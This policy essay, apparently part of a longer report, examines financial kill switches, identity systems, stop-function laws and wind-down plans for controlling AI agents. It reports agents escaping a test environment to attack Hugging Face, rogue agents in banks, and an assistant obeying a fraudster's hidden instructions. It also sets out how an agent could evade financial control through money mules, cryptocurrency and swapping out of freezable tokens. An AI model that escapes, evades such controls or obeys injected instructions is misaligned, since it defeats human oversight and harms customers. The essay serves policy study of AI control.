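In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (September 2025), Peter Denton proposed using access points to control AI agents. Denton works on payment operations at the Bank of England, but he was writing on a staff blog and giving his own views, not the Bank's.

Denton was looking for a substitute for an off switch, because an agent that runs across several cloud services may have no single machine that anyone can unplug. Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the chips that train large models, because governments can detect the chips and measure their use, and the few companies that supply them can refuse to sell. Denton finds the same properties in finance. Banks can add up the amounts paid, and a few firms, such as Visa and the bank-messaging network SWIFT, handle many payments and can see and block them. Cutting off an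 agent's access to payment systems could therefore work as a "kill switch".

Part of this idea comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how firms at the centre of a network can watch what others do and block it. Governments already rely on this power when they make banks look for money laundering. Denton notes that enforcement does not have to be perfect, as long as it makes unwanted activity difficult enough.

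An agent with money can hire people, rent more computers and advertise, so Denton expects payment access to make agents much more capable. He also likes that the policy is reversible, since banks can grant access and later withdraw it, and regulators can relax the rules if the fears about agents prove exaggerated.

He overstates the importance of money when he writes that AI systems cannot act at a meaningful scale without financial access. In July 2026, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) takes these figures from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. The agents presumably did not have to pay for the computers they ran on, so freezing a bank account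 would probably not have slowed them down. Financial control is better suited to agents that must buy what they need, such as the self-funding agents described earlier.

### Five tools

Denton lists five possible rules and leaves the details open. For the lending fund, they might work like this:

1. Registered wallets. The fund company registers the wallet that holds its $10 million and gives its own name as the owner.
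2. Managed programming interfaces. The agent connects to the bank through an interface designed for software, with its own credential. The bank can let it pay savers but not change their account details, and can cancel the credential without locking out the fund's directors.
3. Caps and restrictions on purpose. The bank limits the agent to $300,000 a month in payouts to savers and $20,000 for any one loan.
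4. Flagging of unusual activity. If the agent tries to lend $200,000, the bank holds the payment until a person has reviewed it.
5. Prepared powers to deny service. The banks and an authority agree beforehand who can order a cut-off and on what grounds, so that they do not have to argue about it in an emergency.

Caps depend on registration. A limit of $1,000 a day on each wallet achieves little if an agent can open a hundred wallets and nobody knows they belong to the same agent.

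Harmful payments are difficult to flag because they are rare. Suppose agents make a million payments a day through a bank, and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful payments and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,100 alarms a day, of which 99 would be correct. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the bank would need about 23 reviewers, and about 1,000 harmless payments would be delayed every day.

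Denton would apply these rules only to agents and leave people's freedom over their own money as it is. He suggests central banks could hold the emergency powers and consumer regulators could keep the register, or a new authority could do both. Separate rules for agents work only if banks can tell agents from people, which is hard with their current checks.

### What existing checks can reach

A US bank must identify its customers by collecting and verifying a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number. When the customer is a company, the bank must generally also identify the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The bank then watches for transactions that do not fit what it knows about the customer, and reports suspicious ones to the government. An investigator could use the bank's records to trace the lending fund's account to the people in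 charge of the fund company, but would not learn from them that an agent makes the payments.

Sanctions screening compares the parties to a payment with government lists of people and organisations that banks may not deal with. Since 2018 the US Treasury's list has also included cryptocurrency addresses. Screening only works against someone a government has already identified, and an agent can generate a new address instantly.

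Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens without having the holder's private key. USDC, for example, is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. Its issuer, Circle, can add an address to a blocklist in the contract, which then rejects every transfer into or out of that address, even if the transfer has a valid signature. The freeze therefore works even when the private key is in sealed hardware. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can also destroy frozen tokens and create replacements at another address.

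When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle, which issues USDC, froze the USDC tokens at the listed addresses. Circle could do this even though, as the court in Van Loon later found, nobody could alter Tornado Cash's central programs. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, will require licensed issuers of such tokens to be able to freeze them when a court or agency lawfully orders it.

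Ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them. To avoid a freeze, an agent can swap its stablecoins for ether through a smart contract in seconds.

| Where the agent's money is | Who has checked the owner's identity | Who can block the money |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account in a company's name | The bank | The bank |
| Wallet that a company keeps for the agent | Usually that company | That company, and the issuer of any stablecoins in it |
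| Stablecoins to which only the agent has the key | Possibly nobody | The issuer |
| Ether or bitcoin to which only the agent has the key | Possibly nobody | Nobody, until the agent deals with a regulated service |

Payments on a blockchain can still go through these checks. Seven central banks and more than 40 financial institutions have built Project Agorá, a prototype that puts bank deposits and central-bank reserves on a shared ledger. Bloomberg's *BIS and Banks Build Blockchain Cross-Border Payments Prototype* reports that it settles international payments within seconds, but the payments still pass through banks, which can screen them for sanctions and money laundering.

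### Knowing which agent is paying

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose systems outside the agent that would help others deal with it safely. They compare training an AI to behave well with teaching people to drive, and their "agent infrastructure" with traffic lights and speed cameras. Some of it would tell a bank whom it is dealing with:

- Identity binding verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a vehicle register links a licence plate to a driver.
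- Certification lets someone make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use.
- An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent, meaning the model as it runs for a particular user with its own memory and tools, and carries information such as its certificates.

With agent IDs, a bank could tell the lending agent from a customer's budgeting assistant, even if both ran on the same model. It could then cut off one without affecting the other.

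A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's identity private and disclose it when someone needed it for legal action. But Chan and colleagues warn that people can strip identifying data from a message, and that some online services identify their users only by a pseudonym. Agent IDs are also useful only if other parties recognise them, so early adopters have little reason to use them. Banks could change this by refusing agents without IDs.

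*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, uses a fictional example set in 2030 to show how hard it could become to identify AI agents. A householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

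Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity, which they compare to banks' identity checks, ties each action to the human principal behind it. "Thick" identity separates the agents into lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

A bank needs only the account number to freeze a single account. It needs thin identity to stop the owner from opening another. Thick identity matters if one agent, or a group of copies with the same goal, works through many unrelated owners, because closing one owner's accounts would leave the other owners' accounts available.

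Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would be traceable to the human owners. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions. Because the company's money would be scarce, they expect AIs to share control of it only with others that have the same goals, which would gradually give each company a consistent purpose. That prediction is speculative, but the certificate could be useful even if the prediction is wrong. A bank could refuse agent payments without a valid certificate, and cancelling the certificate would cut off all the company's AIs at once. The certificate would not help against an agent that logs in as a human customer.

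### US banks and outside agents

By October 2026, some customers were already giving AI agents their banking passwords, and Meta had recently launched Muse, a personal assistant that can connect to bank accounts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer. A senior bank official told Axios that banks also struggle to tell whether an agent has a customer's permission or has gone rogue, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

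The banks responded in different ways, according to National Law Review, Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

| Bank | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in as the customer or move money; may read data through approved services |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions; limited read-only access through approved services |
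| Charles Schwab | Blocks attempts to log in for clients or move money; is developing controlled connections |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms |
| Bank of America | Limits access to deposits; wants a human to authorise money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's own risk, under terms that take effect on 24 November |

Some banks are also building official ways for agents to use their systems. The American Bazaar reports that Morgan Stanley planned to let corporate clients' agents retrieve information from its platforms for employee share plans. This resembles Denton's managed interfaces, except that the agents could not use it to make payments.

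The problem seems to be small so far. National Law Review reports that Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts by AI agents to move client money each week, while PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports dozens. No report confirms that a customer lost money. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, an Axios reporter says the agents were largely following their users' instructions, although some did things nobody had approved, such as calling a bank with a complaint. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said most of this activity was "in no way" a cyberattack.

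Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to National Law Review, checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could automatically move the money somewhere that pays 3.3% to 5%. At 4%, a customer with $10,000 would earn $400 a year instead of $10. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool to move customers' cash. When a bank blocks an agent, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the bank is protecting the public from a dangerous agent or itself from competition.

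The restrictions show that banks can turn away agents they detect. They are weaker evidence that Denton's kill switch would work, because it would depend on identifying one dangerous agent among many customers and harmless assistants.

A dispute about customer data may lead to better ways of identifying agents. A 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share data with services that a customer authorises, through interfaces that do not need the customer's password. A court blocked its enforcement, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is rewriting it. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal when an agent is acting for a customer.

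### Arizona's investigation

On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her state had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She did not name the banks or the other companies, and the investigation may not lead to charges. According to Infobae, nobody has disclosed what the agents did or reported any affected customers.

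It is therefore unclear whether agents broke into the banks or customers gave them access. This matters for financial control because a bank can cancel a credential that a customer shared, but cancelling credentials does little to stop an agent that can get in without one.

### What supervisors have said

Financial authorities have mostly told firms how to supervise their own AI agents. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, issued draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), the draft called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. It also suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". Reuters cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector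 respondents said they were using or piloting agents.

The final guidance, published on 15 October, dropped the comparison with employees because agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the guidance tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and to supervise riskier uses more closely. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the guidance's warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank that tested an agent only before launch could miss such a change.

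The FSB's guidance is not binding. Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, also pointed out that the draft's practice on human oversight covered a firm's own agents but not how an agent's actions affect a consumer's payment rights. Most of the trouble with Muse and similar assistants concerns those rights.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good practice on 19 October but proposed no new rules. It expects firms to apply the existing ones, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The regulator found that some firms had deployed AI tools before establishing clear governance, so there was no clear way to raise risks when they emerged.

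Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, discusses payments by agents more directly in *Agentic Payments* (2026). It says that such payments have only a small market share, and it expects limits on an agent's spending to work like the mandate for a direct debit. It warns that similar agents may all react the same way at once, that the technology is becoming concentrated in a few protocols and platforms, and that Europe may depend on foreign providers.

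Denton relies on that same concentration to make control possible. A company that can cut off dangerous agents can also cut off harmless ones, and a fault in its systems could stop thousands of agents at once. If the company is foreign, its home government may decide when it cuts agents off.

None of these statements creates the prepared powers that Denton lists. The US banks acted under their own policies and customer agreements, although regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, according to National Law Review.

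### An agent paid only in cryptocurrency

If the agent described earlier that writes product descriptions accepted only cryptocurrency, and no one else had its private key, no bank could close its account. Denton argues that most meaningful economic activity still depends on regulated finance, and that cryptocurrency users pass through an access point when they convert their coins into ordinary money.

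The agent could avoid converting its coins into ordinary money by renting computers from a host that accepts cryptocurrency. But the host has to pay for electricity and staff, so it will probably convert the coins itself. The host's exchange can trace the coins on the public record and refuse any that came from a blocked address, which gives the host a reason to turn the agent away.

This works better against large sums. An exchange is unlikely to notice $480 a week among payments from thousands of the host's other customers, but $10 million would stand out.

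If the agent keeps its savings in stablecoins, the issuer can freeze them. The agent can avoid this by holding ether, but then the value of its savings will change with the price of ether. With savings of $4,800 it could run for ten weeks without income, and a 30% fall in the price would reduce that to seven. Financial control would therefore hinder such an agent and limit its growth, but a small one with a steady income could keep running.

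### An agent that uses a willing human's account

Criminals pay people known as money mules to move money through their own bank accounts, and an agent could do the same. Suppose it pays 50 people $100 a month each and sends $2,000 a month through each account, so that it spends $5,000 a month to move $100,000. The mules are real customers with genuine documents, so they pass the banks' identity checks, and they don't appear on sanctions lists. When a bank closes one account, the agent loses 2% of its capacity and can recruit someone else.

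Identity binding would not solve this, because it might link the agent to a money mule who doesn't know who built it. But a mule can be imprisoned, unlike a program, and a bank may notice when a student who usually buys groceries starts paying for servers at three in the morning.

The new customer agreements give people another reason not to lend their accounts to agents. From January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat everything an agent does as authorised if the customer gave it access. Wells Fargo's terms also treat every transaction the agent starts as authorised. These terms also apply to an honest customer whose assistant follows a fraudster's hidden instructions and sends away her savings. US regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying in such cases.

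### Freezing the lending fund's money

Suppose a regulator suspects fraud at the lending fund and has its $10 million in cash frozen. If the money is in stablecoins, the freeze works even if the operator refuses to cooperate, forgotten copies of the agent are still running, or the only key is in sealed hardware. It also prevents the operator from taking the money, which stopping the software would not. If the key is lost, an issuer that can replace frozen tokens could still give the money to a liquidator.

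But a freeze also blocks anyone trying to help the savers, who go without $250,000 every month it lasts. If the operator stopped only the software, a standby operator could pay them from the same account the next month.

The borrowers could lose much more. If the fund holds USDC, its frozen address cannot receive tokens, so their repayments fail. The agent, still running, detects that no payments have arrived. After 30 days, the smart contract described earlier starts selling the borrowers' $60 million of security, although they tried to pay on time. Lifting the freeze would not bring back what the contract had sold, although Denton lists reversibility as an advantage of financial control.

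If the fund's cash is in a bank, a partial freeze can avoid much of this harm. The bank could keep accepting repayments but block all outgoing payments except those to savers on a list the regulator has checked. A blocklist like the one for USDC cannot make such exceptions, because it stops every transfer to or from a blocked address. The fund would need a second address for repayments, and somebody would have to tell 2,000 borrowers about it and make sure the smart contract recorded their payments before the 30 days ran out.

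## Legal duties to keep a stop function and a wind-down plan

Freezing the fund's wallet would stop the agent's payments quickly, but it could also lead the smart contract to sell $60 million of the borrowers' collateral. The law could require the fund to prepare for a shutdown in advance by keeping a stop function, so that somebody can halt the agent. It could also require a wind-down plan for halting the agent without wider damage, so that savers still get paid and borrowers still have someone to repay. Lawmakers have required stop functions for several kinds of software. The duty to keep a wind-down plan applies mainly to banks and other financial firms, and it began with businesses run by people.

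### Four rules on stopping software

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must be able to stop | Would it reach the lending fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Brokers and dealers with direct access to a market | Orders that break a limit or look like errors, before they reach the market | No |
| EU "kill functionality" (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Any or all of their unexecuted orders | No |
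| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that build high-risk AI systems, and in part those that use them | The AI system | Probably, from December 2027, if it assesses individuals in the EU |
| EU Data Act, Article 36 | Sellers and deployers of smart contracts for data sharing | The smart contract | No |

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

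The European rule is closer to an off switch, because an investment firm must be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately on every trading venue it uses. The requirement has applied since January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Kill functionality*. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order. Otherwise it could not cancel only a faulty program's orders. Britain's version of the law, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, has the same wording. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, was asked whether firms needed a single button for all their trading. It answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders from any or all venues at once.

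A firm's own switch may fail, so a companion regulation requires the trading venue to have a second one. According to the text on Better Regulation, the venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders and suspend its access, and a regulator can request the suspension.

An unexecuted order is only an offer, but it becomes a contract once another trader accepts it. A power to stop trading does not include a power to undo completed trades, so venues need a policy on cancelling transactions as well as orders, as the FCA's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* sets out.

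The lending fund sends no orders to an exchange, so neither rule applies to it. If it invested its $10 million in listed bonds through a US broker, the broker would have to limit the bond orders, but the rule would still not cover the loans.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a program Knight had stopped using nine years earlier nearly ruined the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

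The old program, Power Peg, split large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. It stopped sending orders when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

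From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Orders with the reused setting then reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders after it had filled the original ones. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and fell behind as trading grew heavier. While the system kept trading, technicians searching for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

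In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company combined with another trading firm the following July. The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million penalty came from the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

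A working limit would have prevented almost all of the loss. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. The law firm WilmerHale concluded from the case that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally (*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*). Knight's staff could also have disconnected the faulty system by hand, but they had no guidance on when to do so and looked for the cause first.

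Even a perfect stop control could not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. The buyer or seller on the other side of each trade was generally entitled to keep the bargain. Knight had to sell the shares it did not want and buy back those it had sold, and it lost about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion. The lending fund would have the same problem if its agent approved 200 fraudulent loans overnight. Revoking the agent's access in the morning would stop further loans, but $4 million would already have gone out.

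### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A company that uses such a system must appoint competent people to supervise it and give them the authority to intervene.

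The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. A baker who borrows in her own name counts as an individual, but one who borrows through a limited company does not. An agent that lends to both would therefore probably count as high-risk. The software firm that built it would have to provide the stop function, and the fund company would have to put somebody in charge of it.

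These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) gives the new dates in the political agreement as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The lending agent is a stand-alone system, so its builder has until 2 December 2027 to comply with Article 14.

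For the fund, the requirement to halt "in a safe state" matters more than the stop button. Engineers know that a robot arm must not drop what it is carrying when it halts. For a lender, a safe state could mean that new loans stop while payouts to savers and reports to the smart contract continue. But Article 14 is meant to prevent risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a missed payment of $25 may not count as one. A supervisor who wanted the fund to prepare for a shutdown would do better to rely on financial regulation.

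### A rule for smart contracts that the EU may delete

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires a stop function in the smart contract itself. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article requires a way to terminate or interrupt the program safely, robust access controls, an archive of the transactions and code, and consistency with the agreement that the program carries out. These requirements apply to businesses that sell applications using smart contracts or deploy smart contracts for others.

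The article covers only agreements to share data. It might apply to a program that releases a baker's sales records to the fund, but not to the program that holds the borrowers' $60 million of security, even though that program could do far more harm.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) supports the deletion and calls the article impracticable. The member states settled their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 36 therefore remained in force in November 2026.

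There are reasonable arguments for deleting the article. If somebody can stop a smart contract, its users have to trust that person, and many people choose smart contracts to avoid that. Nobody can add a stop function to a program that can no longer be changed, and some programs have no seller left to hold responsible, as with the Tornado Cash pools. But a company that sells smart contracts to businesses can easily build in a stop function before release. It would be better to keep the rule for those sellers and extend it to programs that hold other people's money. Deleting the article would not hurt the fund's borrowers, since it does not protect them now.

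### How banks prepare to fail

None of these four rules requires anyone to plan for what happens after the stop. Banks have had to make such plans since the 2008 financial crisis, because a bank that simply closes leaves people unable to pay rent or wages. A resolution plan, or "living will", describes how a bank could fail in an orderly way. Large US banks write their own, while in the EU the authorities write one for each bank.

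The plan identifies the services that customers cannot do without and the staff, software and contracts that each needs, then sets out how to keep those services going. Another bank might buy the failing one, or the authorities might run it as a temporary "bridge bank" until they find a buyer. They might also turn some of its debt into shares so that it can carry on. The aim is to keep payments going, even if the owners lose everything.

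The same distinction helps with the lending fund. Somebody has to keep collecting repayments, paying savers and reporting to the smart contract, but the fund can stop approving new loans, which is the work it most needs an AI agent for.

Another tool, the temporary stay, protects a failing bank's contracts. Many financial contracts let one side end the deal if the other fails. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, it had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Most of its trading partners ended theirs within weeks, which added to the losses. A temporary stay briefly suspends the right to end a contract so that the authorities can move the contracts to a healthy firm. When a US bank fails, the stay lasts until 5 p.m. on the next business day. The other side must still receive any payment that falls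 due.

The fund's contracts with its host, data suppliers and language model provider may let them cancel if the operator changes or goes bankrupt. Ordinary insolvency law restricts some such clauses in many countries, but the special stays that temporarily stop counterparties from cancelling a failing bank's contracts would not cover the fund. The fund could get similar protection if its supplier contracts required a pause of ten business days before cancellation.

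### Replacing a supplier and closing a firm

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with a problem closer to the fund's. Banks, investment firms, fund managers and other regulated financial businesses must prepare for the loss of any outside technology supplier they rely on for an important function. Each business needs a tested exit plan for moving the service and its data elsewhere without disrupting customers. The contract with the supplier must also require it to keep providing the service during the move.

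If the fund had an EU-authorised manager, DORA would apply, and the manager would need a plan for replacing the software supplier that runs the agent. A lending company outside DORA's list of regulated businesses would have no such duty. The Act also relies on the supplier's cooperation, which would be little help if the supplier has disappeared or if only the agent can use the private key.

The Data Act makes it easier to leave suppliers that rent out cloud servers. From 12 January 2027, they may no longer charge customers for switching, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. But the law firm finds it unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only take its data away. The data would matter most to the fund, since Synapse's customers lost access to their savings because of unreliable records.

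Britain has rules for closing a whole firm. The Financial Conduct Authority expects a wind-down plan to cover what would lead the firm to close, who would do the work, how long it would take and how much cash it would need. Investment firms must hold enough money to close in an orderly way. In 2022 the regulator reviewed a sample of firms' plans and found that much of the planning, including the estimates of cash needs, was still immature.

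The duty that best fits the fund applies to British peer-to-peer lending platforms, which connect savers with borrowers. A platform must take reasonable steps to ensure that someone will keep managing its loans under their original terms if it closes. It must also keep a manual that would help an outsider take over.

Lenders often meet this need with a standby operator, called a backup servicer. A "cold" standby has signed a contract but receives little data, so it may need months to take over. A "warm" standby regularly receives the loan records and has practised loading them. A "hot" standby keeps a parallel system running and could take over within days. The fund would hardly be better off with a cold standby than in the sudden stop described earlier, when savers went three months without payment.

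### What happened when firms failed

The bank failures of March 2023 tested this planning. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank. It had filed its first resolution plan only the previous December. The authorities did not find a buyer over the weekend. They guaranteed all deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, and moved the business to a bridge bank.

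An emergency guarantee, rather than the bank's plan, preserved the essential service by letting customers use their money on Monday. Two weeks later First Citizens Bank bought about $72 billion of the bank's assets at a discount of $16.5 billion, or 23%, so the 20% discount in the fund's sudden stop is not extreme.

The weekend went more smoothly for the bank's British subsidiary. The Bank of England first said it would put the subsidiary into an insolvency procedure, but then used its legal powers to sell it to HSBC for £1 before Monday's opening. Customers carried on as before. The sale worked better than the announced procedure, which is an argument for giving authorities several options.

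Swiss authorities had spent years planning for the failure of Credit Suisse. When the bank came close to collapse in March 2023, they set the plan aside and arranged a takeover by its rival UBS with state support. The Financial Stability Board later judged that the plan had been a workable alternative, although it found unresolved problems with applying foreign securities law to the conversion of debt into shares. Nobody knows whether the plan would have worked, because it was never used. But the case shows that officials can be reluctant to try such a plan for the first time during a panic.

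Smaller lenders are better comparisons for the fund. Lendy, a British peer-to-peer platform for property loans, collapsed in May 2019 with more than £160 million outstanding, over half of it in default. Administrators spent years collecting on the loans, and many investors lost money. Zopa, an older platform, decided in late 2021 to close its peer-to-peer business while it was still healthy. Its own bank bought the remaining loans at full value, so investors got their money back without waiting for borrowers to repay.

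Money seems to have mattered more than planning in these cases. Savers and depositors did well when a buyer or government could pay, and no standby operator could have made up the losses on Lendy's bad loans. A plan can prevent losses caused by the shutdown itself, such as missed payments and rushed sales, but not losses the lender has already made.

### A wind-down plan for the lending fund

Most of the preparation has to happen before the first loan. The loan agreements should name the fund company as the lender and allow it to transfer the loans. A warm standby operator should receive every saver's and borrower's balance each night and check the totals against the bank's figures each week. If the cash is in stablecoins, the standby and a law firm should each hold one of three keys, any two of which can move the money. The smart contract should accept payment reports from the standby as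 well as from the agent. An independent custodian should hold $1.5 million to pay for transferring the loans.

The fund also needs to decide who can start the plan. The operator may lose more by stopping the agent than by leaving it on, so a trustee who represents the savers should have the power too. The plan should name observable events that trigger it, such as a payment to an unknown address, defaults at twice the expected rate, or the operator's insolvency. Unlike Knight's staff, the trustee would act before looking for the cause.

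1. Stop new loans, in the first hour. The operator closes the application page and tells the 50 people with open offers that it has withdrawn them. It sets aside $600,000 for the 30 applicants who have already signed, and a person checks those loans for fraud before paying them out.
2. Freeze the keys, also in the first hour. The operator and the bank cancel the agent's power to make payments, including any authorisations it has already issued. Repayments must still be able to come in. The standby takes over the reports to the smart contract, so that it does not sell the borrowers' security. The operator keeps a copy of the agent's records for investigators.
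3. Appoint the standby operator, on the first day. Its contract already exists, so the trustee only has to activate it. The standby compares its balances with the bank's and tells savers, borrowers and suppliers that the agent no longer acts for the fund.
4. Continue payouts from cash, from the next monthly date. The standby pays the usual $250,000 but suspends withdrawals to prevent a run on the cash.
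5. Transfer the loans, over several months. The fund company can sell them to another lender or keep them and let the standby collect the repayments.
6. Close. Once the last loan is sold or repaid, the fund distributes the remaining money, ends every copy of the agent and dissolves the company.

Even if every borrower stopped paying and the fund had to cover the $1.5 million transfer and the $600,000 of signed loans, the remaining $7.9 million would last for 31 months of payouts. But if many of the loans were worthless, part of what savers received as interest would be their own savings. The plan should therefore treat each payment as an advance on the final settlement. If other creditors have equal claims, the payments may have to stop until a liquidator has worked out everyone's share.

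Common law usually lets a lender transfer its right to repayment without the borrower's consent, unless the agreement forbids it. Borrowers need notice so they pay the right company. The lender cannot get rid of its own unfulfilled promises in the same way, which is another reason to deal with the 30 signed loans first.

The savers would lose less money by waiting. If six months of preparation reduced the discount on the loans from 20% to 5%, a sale would cost them $2 million instead of $8 million. The fund could also keep the loans. If they all had five years left and the standby charged 1% of the outstanding balance each year, its fees would total about $1.1 million, assuming nobody defaulted. But some savers would wait five years for the last of their money, and those who need it sooner might sensibly prefer the sale.

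The plan would fail at the second step if the only key to the cash were in sealed hardware, because cancelling the agent's access would leave no one able to reach the $10 million. A law on wind-down plans should therefore require that a second way to reach the money exist from the start.

### Objections to a duty to plan

Wind-down plans cost money every year, and most funds will never use theirs. Suppose the standby charges $150,000 a year, or 0.3% of the savers' money. On the earlier figures, it would save $8.5 million in a sudden stop, so it is worth the fee only if the chance of one is above about 1.8% a year.

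Cost is also a reason to make the duty compulsory. A fund that pays for a standby can lose savers to a rival that does not, unless every fund has to pay for one. The duty should still depend on how much an agent owes other people. An agent that sells product descriptions for $1.50 each needs an off switch and a way to refund its customers, but not a resolution manual.

An untested plan may falsely reassure savers, but testing can also lose money. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a recovery test over a weekend. One trading desk kept using the test data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and the SEC puts the loss at nearly $7.5 million. The fund could test more safely by having the standby make one real monthly payout each year from a separate account that holds only $250,000. This would show whether the standby had the right names and balances, but not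 how it would cope in a panic.

Someone could also misuse a stop function. A thief who stole the trustee's credential could halt the fund and demand a ransom, or a rival could bribe someone to halt it. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown reduces this risk but slows the response. A sensible compromise would let one person pause new loans but require two to move money.

The hardest objection to a duty to plan is that some agents have no regulated operator for it to bind. The developer of an unstoppable agent may be anonymous or dead. Lawmakers could require hosts and other access points to ask for a named standby before serving an agent that holds more than, say, $1 million of other people's money. This would reach some large agents but miss those that hide what they are or use services abroad.

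A developer could instead write part of the wind-down into the smart contract before releasing the agent. If 60 days passed without anyone on an approved list confirming that the agent was supervised, the contract could stop selling collateral and let each saver withdraw the same percentage of her deposit. No law can force an anonymous developer to include this, but savers could refuse to deposit money without it. It would protect only the $10 million in the contract. A person or company would still have to collect the $40 million the bakers owe.
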